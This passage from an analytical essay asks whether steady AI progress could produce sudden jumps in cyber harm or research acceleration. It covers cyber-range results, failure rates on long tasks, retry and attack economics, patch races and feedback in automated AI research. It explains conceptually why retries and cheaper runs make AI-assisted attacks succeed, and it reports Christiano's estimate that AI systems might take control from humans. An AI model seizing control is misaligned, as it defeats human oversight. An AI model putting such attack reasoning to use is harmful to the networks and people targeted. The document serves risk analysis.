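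AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while the two newer models solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

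This is a steeper change than anything on The Last Ones, but the underlying gain in ability may not have been small. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular also measured a sharp increase and found that the model exploited previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had not identified. AISI's test also had limitations. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no human or AI responders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a setup error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

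### Independence and recovery from errors

The 32-step illustration assumes that the steps are independent. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply step probabilities in a similar way to model cyberattacks. They note that multiplying is always valid if each probability is conditional on success in the earlier steps. The calculation becomes unreliable when it uses one average figure for every step and every target.

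Suppose a model has 99% reliability per step against the weaker half of all networks and 91% against the stronger half. Its average reliability of 95% would suggest a success rate of 19%, but it actually compromises 73% of the weak networks and 5% of the strong ones, or 39% overall. The rise is also more gradual than in the simple chain, because the model becomes reliable against weak networks well before strong ones. Alternative routes also make the chain less likely to fail. If a step has two independent routes, each of which works 80% of the time, the attacker gets past it 96% of the time.

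Error recovery has a larger effect, and it can raise the completion rate without any improvement in first-time accuracy. Suppose a model gets a step right first time with probability p, and notices and repairs a fraction r of its errors. Its effective reliability per step is then p + (1 − p)r. If the model gets 90% of steps right first time and never repairs an error, it completes the 32-step chain 3.4% of the time. If it repairs half of its errors, its effective reliability rises to 95% and it completes the chain 19% of the time. If it repairs nine errors in ten, its effective reliability rises to 99% and it completes the chain 73% of the time.

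There is some evidence that models have improved in this way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* examined failed runs by GPT-4 and a later model, and found the later one much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them. A large token budget also helps, because it allows more attempts at each step.

Active defenders reduce r. If a mistake raises an alarm and someone shuts the attacker out, the model cannot fix the mistake. Even a small risk of detection adds up over a long chain. If each step carried a 5% risk that a defender would notice and end the attack, only 19% of otherwise successful attempts would reach the end. Completion rates on a range without defenders could therefore be several times higher than they would be against a well-monitored company.

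### How failure accumulates over longer tasks

Most real tasks do not divide neatly into 32 steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a version of the chain that needs no step count. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, assumed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a human would need. If H is the agent's 50% time horizon and L is the length of the task, then

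chance of success = 0.5^(L/H)

In this model, H works like the half-life of a radioactive element. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Setting the formula equal to 0.8 gives L = 0.32H, so the 80% time horizon is about a third of the 50% one. The 99% time horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% one.

The formula also shows how long a jump would take. On a 20-hour task, for example, an agent with a time horizon of 5 hours would succeed 6% of the time, and one with a time horizon of 40 hours would succeed 71% of the time. That increase requires the time horizon to double three times, which would take about a year at the recent pace of one doubling every four months. Getting from 50% to 99% on the same task would take another six doublings or so, about two years. The steep part of the curve therefore lasts long enough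 for a developer to notice it.

METR's data fit the model only roughly. The 80% time horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% ones, while the model predicts about 3 times. Ord originally thought that noise could explain the difference, but in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton showing that agents fail less often per minute later in a task. Hamilton's formula raises L/H to a power, usually about 0.6, before using it as the exponent of 0.5.

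With that change, the same three doublings raise the agent's chance of success on the 20-hour task from 20% to 63%. The agent is more dangerous at the start than the constant rate implies, and the later rise is much less abrupt. Very high reliability also becomes harder to predict, because Hamilton's formula and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's gives a 99% time horizon one-twentieth as long.

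The cause of the flatter curve is also disputed. Agents may become less likely to fail the longer they work on a task. Or each task may have its own constant failure rate, with agents failing early on the hard tasks, so that the easy tasks make up the tail. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve like METR's cannot rule out even a failure rate that rises within each task. The overall curve matters more than its cause for total harm across many targets, but the cause matters a great deal for one attacker with one target, because it determines whether trying again is worthwhile.

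### Repetition

If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in m attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^m. With 90% reliability per step, a 32-step attempt has a 3.4% chance of success, but someone who tries 100 times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of reliability.

| Reliability per step | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts |
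|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 8% |
| 85% | 0.6% | 42% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 97% |
| 95% | 19% | over 99.9% |

A single attempt has an even chance of success when reliability per step reaches about 98%. With 100 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is even at about 86%. Many retries therefore make the jump happen at a lower reliability, where a tester who ran the model ten times would probably see it fail every time.

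Attempts are already cheap. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a run of 100 million tokens on AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models that anyone can download. A hundred runs would therefore cost between about $119 and $8,500, depending on the model. The low price matters only if each run has a real chance of success, and GLM-5.2 completed an average of just 11 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones.

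Repeated attempts may not be independent. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, while about 60% would be expected if the runs were independent. An agent that fails because a task is too hard for it will probably fail again.

In the extreme case, a model with an average success rate of 3.4% might always succeed against 3.4% of networks and never against the rest. A hundred attempts on one network would be no better than one, but one attempt on each of 100 different networks would produce three or four successes on average. Repeated attempts therefore help a criminal who will accept any victim more than a spy who needs one particular target. The spy also risks alerting the defenders with the first failed attempt.

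### Break-even cost

An attacker who wants money has a reason to attack when the chance of success times the reward exceeds the cost of trying. Suppose an attempt has a 1% chance of earning $10,000, so it is worth $100 on average. If each attempt costs $120, the attacker loses an average of $20 per attempt and has no reason to start. If the cost falls to $90, the attacker gains an average of $10 per attempt and has a reason to run as many as possible. A thousand attempts would produce about ten victims where there had been none, although the cost fell by only a quarter and the chance of success did not change. Better capability can have the same effect without a fall in cost, since an attack that costs $120 per attempt becomes profitable when its success rate passes 1.2%.

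Costs have fallen by much more than a quarter. Help Net Security reports that the median successful run on Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Irregular found that successful runs with GPT-6 Astra were also substantially cheaper than with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. At least one developer has treated a fall in cost as a danger sign in itself. Magic, which builds coding models, set one of its cyber thresholds at a tenfold fall in what certain attacks cost an expert, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

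For long tasks, though, reliability affects profitability much more than price does. *Agent economics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument from Ord's constant failure rate. The cost of a human worker rises in proportion to the length of the task. The cost of one AI success rises exponentially, because the agent needs more and more attempts. If a human costs w per hour and the agent costs c for the same amount of work, the two are equally expensive at a length of

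L = H × log₂(w/c)

Suppose an agent has a time horizon of one hour and costs a thousandth as much as a human. It is then cheaper than the human on tasks of up to about 10 hours. Halving its price extends that limit to 11 hours, while doubling its time horizon extends it to 20. The post concludes that price cuts alone hardly move the limit, though a small cut can still make a task just beyond it worthwhile. The formula behind these figures assumes a constant failure rate, which Ord has since abandoned.

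The leap in the $100 example depends on every attacker facing the same costs and rewards. If rewards are instead spread evenly between $2,000 and $20,000, with the same 1% chance of success, then cutting the cost from $120 to $90 raises the share of targets worth attacking from 44% to 61%. That increase is noticeable but much smaller than the leap from zero. Computing is also only part of the cost, because a criminal has to turn access into money and avoid arrest. If computing makes up $15 of a $120 attempt, free computing still leaves a cost of $105, and the attack in the $100 example loses money.

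A sudden leap in the volume of attacks therefore requires many similar attackers, similar targets, and costs that are mostly for computing. Mass fraud may come close to meeting these conditions, but attacks on power grids clearly don't. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in its latest annual report that AI makes attacks cheaper and allows more of them, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. This is evidence that AI raises the volume of attacks, but not that volume leaps at a break-even point.

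### Races between attack and repair

When a software flaw becomes public, attackers start working on a way to exploit it, and the owners of affected systems start installing the patch. The outcome depends on who finishes first, so a modest gain in speed can reverse it.

Suppose that owners take 10 days on average to install a patch, and nearly all of them finish between day 6 and day 14. Attackers who need 14 days to build a working exploit find about 2% of systems still unpatched. If they need 10 days, they find half unpatched, and if they need 6 days, 98%. Going from 14 days to 6 makes attackers a little more than twice as fast, but it raises the number of exposed systems more than 40-fold. Since one exploit usually works on every copy of the same software, attackers can reach all those systems at about the same time.

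The jump is sharp only because these owners all patch at about the same time. If half of the remaining systems get the patch every 10 days, 38% are still open on day 14 and 66% on day 6. Moving the attack from day 14 to day 6 then less than doubles exposure, and much of the damage was already possible before the attackers sped up. This slower patching is probably closer to reality, since many organizations leave old flaws open for years. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, also pointed to old flaws in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, he warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale, not because AI has made new kinds of attack possible.

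Experts take the race between attackers and defenders seriously. Epoch AI inferred from its review of Mythos Preview that, if such abilities became widely available, owners would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Jackson and colleagues note that Meta's own policy lists the automated exploitation of unknown flaws "before defenders can find and patch them" as an outcome to prevent. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. None of these sources compares measured exploit times with measured patch times. Without that comparison, we can't tell how close the crossing point is or whether attackers have already passed it.

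Defenders can use the same models. If AI made both sides twice as fast, an exploit that took 14 days would take 7, the average patch would take 5 days instead of 10, and the same 2% of systems would still be open. Epoch AI reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks. Mythos Preview also raises fewer false alarms than earlier models, which saves human reviewers time. But finding a flaw doesn't protect a system until its owner installs the patch, and how soon that happens often depends on testing, maintenance schedules and old equipment, which a better model does little to change.

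## Could automated AI research turn steady progress into a sudden acceleration?

The mechanisms described so far concern what people can do with AI as its capability grows. Automated AI R&D, the use of AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems, could change how fast that capability grows. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" for an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The paper focuses on software because a better model can be used in the research almost immediately, while better chips usually require years of construction and manufacturing.

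### A feedback loop with a critical point

Most feedback loops do not run away. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI to nuclear fission, where each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 100 neutrons produce 99 more, a burst of 1,000 neutrons dies out within about a thousand generations. If they produce 101, the same burst grows to about 21 million over the same span. Adding a little more uranium is enough to move the reaction from the first case to the second, with no change in the underlying physics.

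The simplest model of automated research has a similar critical point. Let A be the quality of AI software, roughly how much useful work it gets out of a fixed stock of chips. Let r be the number of times A doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once. A low r means that ideas quickly become harder to find. Three steps give the result:

1. To double A, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.
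2. If AI does all the research, doubling A also doubles the speed at which the work gets done.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues' figure for the recent pace of software progress. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
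|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 20 years |
| 1 | 1 | 3 years 9 months |
| 1.3 | 0.85 | 2 years |

With r = 1.3, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 30 months. That cannot happen because computation has physical limits, so r must eventually fall below 1. The model does not show how much progress would occur before then.

A value of r below 1 does not rule out a sudden burst, either. Suppose r is 0.7, but full automation immediately makes research ten times faster because AI researchers vastly outnumber human ones. Eight doublings would then take about 13 months instead of three years, and the ninth would be the first to take longer than a doubling takes today. If companies automate research gradually, the same boost would be spread over a longer period.

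### Estimates of r

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would put all three subfields above the critical point. But the 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values at which progress would fade.

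Chan and colleagues averaged these estimates and calculated that, after full automation, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months, AI would be progressing ten times as fast as today. The first four doublings would take a little over a year, but the next five would take less than five months. Progress during the first year would be clearly faster than before but not yet extraordinary.

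The 17-month figure depends on averaged estimates in which doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. This is hard to reconcile with Chan and colleagues' own point that extra researchers tend to duplicate each other's work. If the rate of progress instead rises only in proportion to the number of researchers and r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about two years.

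The data behind r are also poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which gives the wrong answer if much of the progress came from neighboring fields. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some gains that look like better software may have come from more chips, which would make estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, which would make them too low.

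### What happens if compute is fixed?

AI researchers need chips to run experiments, but in a software-only acceleration the supply of chips stays roughly constant. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research input and labor for one-third, doubling labor alone raises total input by only 26%, which is a third of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. According to a summary of Ho and Whitfill's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, this correction cuts the effective returns to about a third of their previous value, and they fall below 1.

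That calculation lets labor substitute for compute indefinitely, though ever less effectively. A harsher version sets a ceiling on speed. Tom Davidson examines it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a standard formula from economics in which K is compute and L is research labor:

pace of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, the pace can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ), no matter how many AI researchers there are or how clever they are. One estimate for American manufacturing is −0.4, which would limit AI progress to about six times today's pace. Estimates across the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the limit between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

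Davidson doubts that these figures apply to AI research. Economists usually estimated them where the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, whereas automation could multiply research labor many thousands of times. The estimates capture the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. More efficient software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. Davidson's best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0. At −0.2, progress could reach at most about 32 times today's pace, a limit that would hardly matter in the early stages.

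A skeptic can answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs, and more efficient software does not make those more plentiful. Davidson replies that such experiments became scarcer over the past decade, since training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet software progress did not slow. This is a good argument against a tight limit, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if compute stopped growing, because researchers' compute grew rapidly throughout that decade.

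Chan and colleagues conclude from Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Training time could also limit acceleration. At ten times today's pace, software would double in quality every two weeks, but a frontier training run can take three months or more. Companies would have to improve existing models instead of training new ones, or find ways to train much faster.

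Data may be less of an obstacle, although Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Forethought replies that part of software progress is learning the same things from less data. AI research also has an advantage over fields such as biology because an agent can quickly test whether a change to a training program works.

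### Is the loop already strong enough?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much each gain in capability must help researchers for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They do not assume that AI does all the research.

They assume that each doubling of software efficiency takes about twice as much research effort as the last, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year recently. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To keep up the pace, those 4.5 points must roughly double research productivity, or raise it by about 15% per point.

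The most generous figure for what AI has achieved so far comes from Anthropic staff, who reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8, that is a productivity gain of 9% per point. In the simple model, each doubling would then take about 1.35 times as long as the last, almost the same as with r = 0.7. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

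An average over 16 points could hide a recent crossing of the threshold. If nearly all of the fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the recent return was about 19% per point, above the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was 2.5-fold and came equally late, the recent return was about 12%, still below the threshold. Both calculations also treat people's productivity as the productivity of the whole research effort, which includes experiments on scarce chips.

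Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose a training process has two parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient, and improving it further can never make the whole process more than twice as efficient as it was originally. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, because AI helps most where results are easy to check. They also think that abilities useful for AI research, coding and mathematics could accelerate well before those that most of the economy needs.

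Progress below the threshold can still be fast, because companies keep buying chips and hiring. The threshold only marks where AI could sustain the acceleration by itself.

### How much faster are researchers working?

AI companies now delegate a lot of research work to models. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. They also report that in August 2026 AI did 26% of the company's R&D work with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1% in March. These figures don't show how much sooner the research is finished.

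Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated in July 2026 how much a rise in code output would increase research output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI had not helped with the other half. In the simplest economic model, research output then rises by a factor of 8 to the power of 0.5, or about 2.8.

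This result hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers need relatively little of it and spend most of their time on other things. Producing eight times as much code then implies that AI has made coding much faster, by about 23-fold per hour in one of Kwa's cases. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a fourfold speed-up per hour is enough to explain the eightfold output. Kwa's estimate is 2.75 in the first case and 3.07 in the second.

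It does depend heavily on what the new code is worth. Kwa gives three reasons why the true gain could be smaller:

- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In an earlier METR experiment, developers who were allowed to use AI added perhaps 1.8 times as many lines. Correcting for that, and for AI helping less with high-stakes code, lowers the gain to between 1.8 and 2.1.
- Researchers may be producing code that they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool for visualizing a project's tasks.
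- They may write more code than is useful because it has become fun. Developers in the same METR experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it. Surveys give a similarly wide range. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies also track how researchers divide their time and how much they spend on people and compute, because benchmarks alone are a poor measure of real productivity. Time records would particularly help with Kwa's estimate, since the two cases above imply that researchers now spend either 17% or 95% of their time coding.

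Overall progress speeds up by less than researchers do, because it also depends on compute. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that the overall speed-up is the researcher speed-up to the power of 0.55. By this rule, making researchers 2.5 times as productive speeds up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7. Researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of overall progress, which is the threshold Anthropic uses. The 1.7 figure is fairly close to the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR later found in Anthropic's capability scores. This slightly supports both estimates, but they cover different periods and rest on different weak assumptions.

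### Automating tasks and automating the process

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, responded in September 2026 to Anthropic's chart of how much R&D work its models complete. He thought people had jumped from one claim to another, when delegating a task is different from automating it, automating tasks is different from automating the process that connects them, and even an automated process may not speed up progress, let alone cause an explosion.

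Narayanan's main evidence is software engineering. Many teams now have AI write almost all their code, but they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. A year earlier, people had expected this change to make engineers obsolete and produce far more new software. Narayanan expects the same pattern in AI research, with AI doing whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task and humans doing the essential work in between, which is hard to formalize. He expects no sudden change even when AI can do all of the specified tasks.

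If humans have to do a fifth of the research process at their present speed, the whole process can never go more than five times as fast, and if they have to do a twentieth, the limit is 20 times. The human bottleneck that Narayanan describes therefore rules out a runaway loop but allows a large acceleration if the human share is small. That share could also shrink as models improve. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks, though they add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

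Kwa's analysis is some evidence against a strict bottleneck. If coding were half of researchers' work and they could use new code only in fixed proportion to the other half, even infinitely fast coding would at most double their code output, because they would spend all the time they saved on their other work. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold. Narayanan could answer that much of the extra code is worth little, a caveat Kwa also makes. METR's finding that Anthropic's use of AI caused most of the company's recent acceleration is harder to reconcile with Narayanan's view, although the index METR used favors tasks that are easy to check.

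### The argument from human brains

Another argument for a sudden change does not depend on AI doing research. According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's but is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, without gaining a special module for engineering, yet only humans have gone to the moon. The supplement infers that intelligence has at least one threshold where small improvements produce a large difference in kind. Nobody knows what that threshold was for humans, so we can't tell how close AI is to a similar one.

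AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives several replies. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for science or engineering. If it had selected for those abilities, chimpanzee-sized brains might have been fairly good at them, in which case the gap between chimpanzees and humans is weak evidence about what happens when developers pursue such abilities deliberately. Human success may also owe more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence, and AI systems already learn from both. Finally, if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using as much of it as they could, so there would be no sudden opportunity.

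The history of language models weakens the simplest version of the brain argument. By the supplement's figures, the largest models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or five fourfold increases. Models became far more useful, but no single fourfold increase set them as far apart from their predecessors as humans are from chimpanzees. The supplement allows for this by suggesting that the missing piece might be long-term memory or continuous learning instead of size. That version is harder to refute, but it gives less reason to expect a jump at any particular time.

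AI Impacts was just as skeptical of the feedback argument. It pointed out that feedback loops are common but very rarely move fast or far enough to dominate, and that discontinuities equal to more than ten years of progress are rare in the history of technology. But it said quantitative models that implied very fast growth would strengthen the case. The estimates of r are models of that kind. They fall well short of proof, but they make the feedback argument stronger than it was when AI Impacts assessed it.

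### Fast takeoff without a jump

"Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In 2018, Christiano held that takeoff would be continuous but very fast, which requires neither a brain-like threshold nor a single breakthrough. In the Hinton Lectures of November 2026, he said that much faster gains in capability were likely within a year or two, as AI began to automate AI research the way it had already automated mathematics. He expects this could soon lead to billions of AI agents better than the best humans at almost everything. He also sees a high risk that AI systems will take control from humans within three years, and some risk within 6 to 12 months.

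Christiano said explicitly that he has no quantitative model for the risk of a takeover, and that any number he gave would be a subjective opinion. The supplement argues for similar urgency on different grounds. It treats a fast takeoff as fairly likely, but its prediction of disaster requires only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses humans. The possibility of a threshold matters to this argument mainly because it could leave little time to react once AI is visibly close to human level.

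Other forecasts are more cautious, though they concern different events. In 2025, Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40%, defining it as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without more hardware. In August of that year, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) how likely the growth rate of effective compute was to triple by 2029, a much milder acceleration. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. All these estimates predate the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic, which began in late 2025.

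## When do steady gains have only gradual effects?

Total harm can rise gradually even if every attacker and every target changes abruptly. A single attacker or network has a tipping point, the level of capability at which an attack becomes profitable or the attacker can finish a long chain of steps. But there are many attackers and networks, and they are unlikely to reach their tipping points at the same time.

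### Averaging over many tipping points

Suppose a capability index rises from 9 to 11, and the tipping points of a large group of targets follow a bell curve centered on 10. The standard deviation, s, measures how widely those points are spread. At index level x,

share of targets tipped = Φ((x − 10)/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Standard deviation (s) | Share tipped at 9 | Share tipped at 11 | Fastest possible rise per index point |
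|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 40 percentage points |
| 3 | 37% | 63% | 13 percentage points |
| 10 | 46% | 54% | 4 percentage points |

The gain in capability is the same in every row, and each target still goes from safe to vulnerable in a single step. If the index rises by two points a year, the share of vulnerable targets takes one year to rise from 16% to 84% when s is 1, and ten years when s is 10.

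The calculation gives every target equal weight, but real targets differ in value, so harm can still jump when one very valuable target reaches its tipping point. The calculation also assumes that tipping points are fixed, but an attacker who shares a working exploit lowers the skill other attackers need, which moves many tipping points at once.

The total therefore jumps only if the tipping points lie close together or move together. Shared software can cause this, because one exploit may work on every copy. Reliance on a single safeguard can also cause it. If one developer's access restrictions are all that keep a capability from criminals, every criminal gains it as soon as the restrictions fail, regardless of skill or money.

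### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A recent emergency shows how closely systems must match to count as running "the same software." On October 21, 2026, news broke of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by tens of millions of web applications. The flaws, called PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on someone else's server. Legal 500's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that three teams had found them independently with the help of AI. Governments advised affected organizations to go offline until a patch was ready, and several government websites in Europe went offline, according to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*

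The internet company Cloudflare saw hundreds of thousands of attack attempts within two hours of disclosure and eventually millions, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026). Yet on October 22, German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked so far, according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026). Two weeks after the patch, the security company Kaspersky knew of break-ins but no large-scale compromise.

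In @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026), Kaspersky explains that the attack depends on how PHP was built, its memory settings, the way the server handles requests, and the particular application. This makes it hard to write an exploit that works everywhere. Tens of millions of servers shared the flaw, but the threshold for exploiting it still varied among them.

The best-documented break-ins happened where the targets were more alike. Attackers scanned about 19,000 firewalls, picked 240, and broke into 24 of them and one management server, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems*. They focused on one manufacturer's devices running an older version of its operating system. Each break-in could take less than 15 minutes. The attackers had AI tools, but the exact role of those tools is unclear.

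This is some evidence for both parts of the averaging argument. The variety of the web slowed the attack, and a group of similar machines let attackers repeat it. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) points out that many PHP servers run exactly the same version, so more such groups probably exist. The number of known break-ins is a minimum. Legal 500 warns that an attacker who only reads a server's memory may leave no trace in its logs.

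### Capability is not power

Arvind Narayanan also doubts that automating research tasks will cause a sudden acceleration. He and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reason to expect gradual effects in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and adoption, when people and businesses decide to use those products. Each stage has its own speed limits. A hospital that buys a better model still has to train staff, change its procedures and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's transformative economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did.

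Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can outperform people at a wide range of tasks. They think AGI would be neither as unmistakable as the first atomic explosion nor as quick to change world politics, though many people imagine it as a similar milestone. No particular level of ability stands out as the line, and a company that announced it had crossed one would not have changed anything outside the company by doing so.

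The view that steady gains have only gradual effects draws on a distinction between capability and power. A system may be able to run a company's finances, but it has no power over them until someone gives it access and authority. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a long causal chain between capability and its effects on society, with many points at which people can intervene. It argues that this would hold even if AI began to improve itself.

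The way businesses use AI agents fits this account. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) cites a study of more than a hundred people who build them. Of the deployed agents that the researchers could measure, 68% took at most ten steps before a human intervened. The builders deliberately limited the agents because they needed reliability more than capability.

Skorburg also shows that an agent's usefulness depends heavily on whether the user needs it to succeed once or every time. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent tries, but only a 41% chance of succeeding all four times. Criminals can often make do with one success in several tries, while accountants need something close to success every time, so the same model may be good enough for crime well before it is good enough for accounting.

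Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow adoption offers little protection against misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they write that an attacker can cause harm without going through organizational adoption. Their argument depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover.

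Kapoor and Narayanan offer the history of automated bug-finding as a precedent. For years, free tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing. But the earlier arrival of internet worms was rougher, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect the AI transition to be smooth by default either, and they consider schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk.

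The "normal technology" view is that society can adapt to misuse, though sudden harm could still occur along the way. Kapoor and Narayanan describe one way this could happen. If governments rely mainly on a single common safeguard, restricting access to advanced models, a breakthrough that makes training cheap could defeat it, and the damage would be greater because nobody had built other defenses.

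### More flaws found, few known to be exploited

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 when it was about as good at cyberattacks as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and no cyber catastrophe followed. This is evidence against the idea that any model near that level brings immediate disaster. Epoch AI notes that skeptics also cited it as a reason to relax about Mythos. But the version of Mythos that Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger, so the release of GPT-5.5 didn't test what would happen if everyone had that version.

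The sharpest jump of 2026 was in the number of flaws defenders found. The spring spike at 21 organizations may partly reflect higher spending on looking for flaws, but Epoch AI expected the figures to grow further because flaws are recorded some time after they are found. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the tools the project had used before.

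Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), up from nearly 1,000 in September, which was already about ten times the normal monthly number. Microsoft credits AI for the volume, but attackers were known to be already exploiting only one of the October flaws. By then Microsoft's recorded flaws for the year had passed 4,000, and the US government had added 26 Microsoft flaws to its list of those under active attack, fewer than one for every 150.

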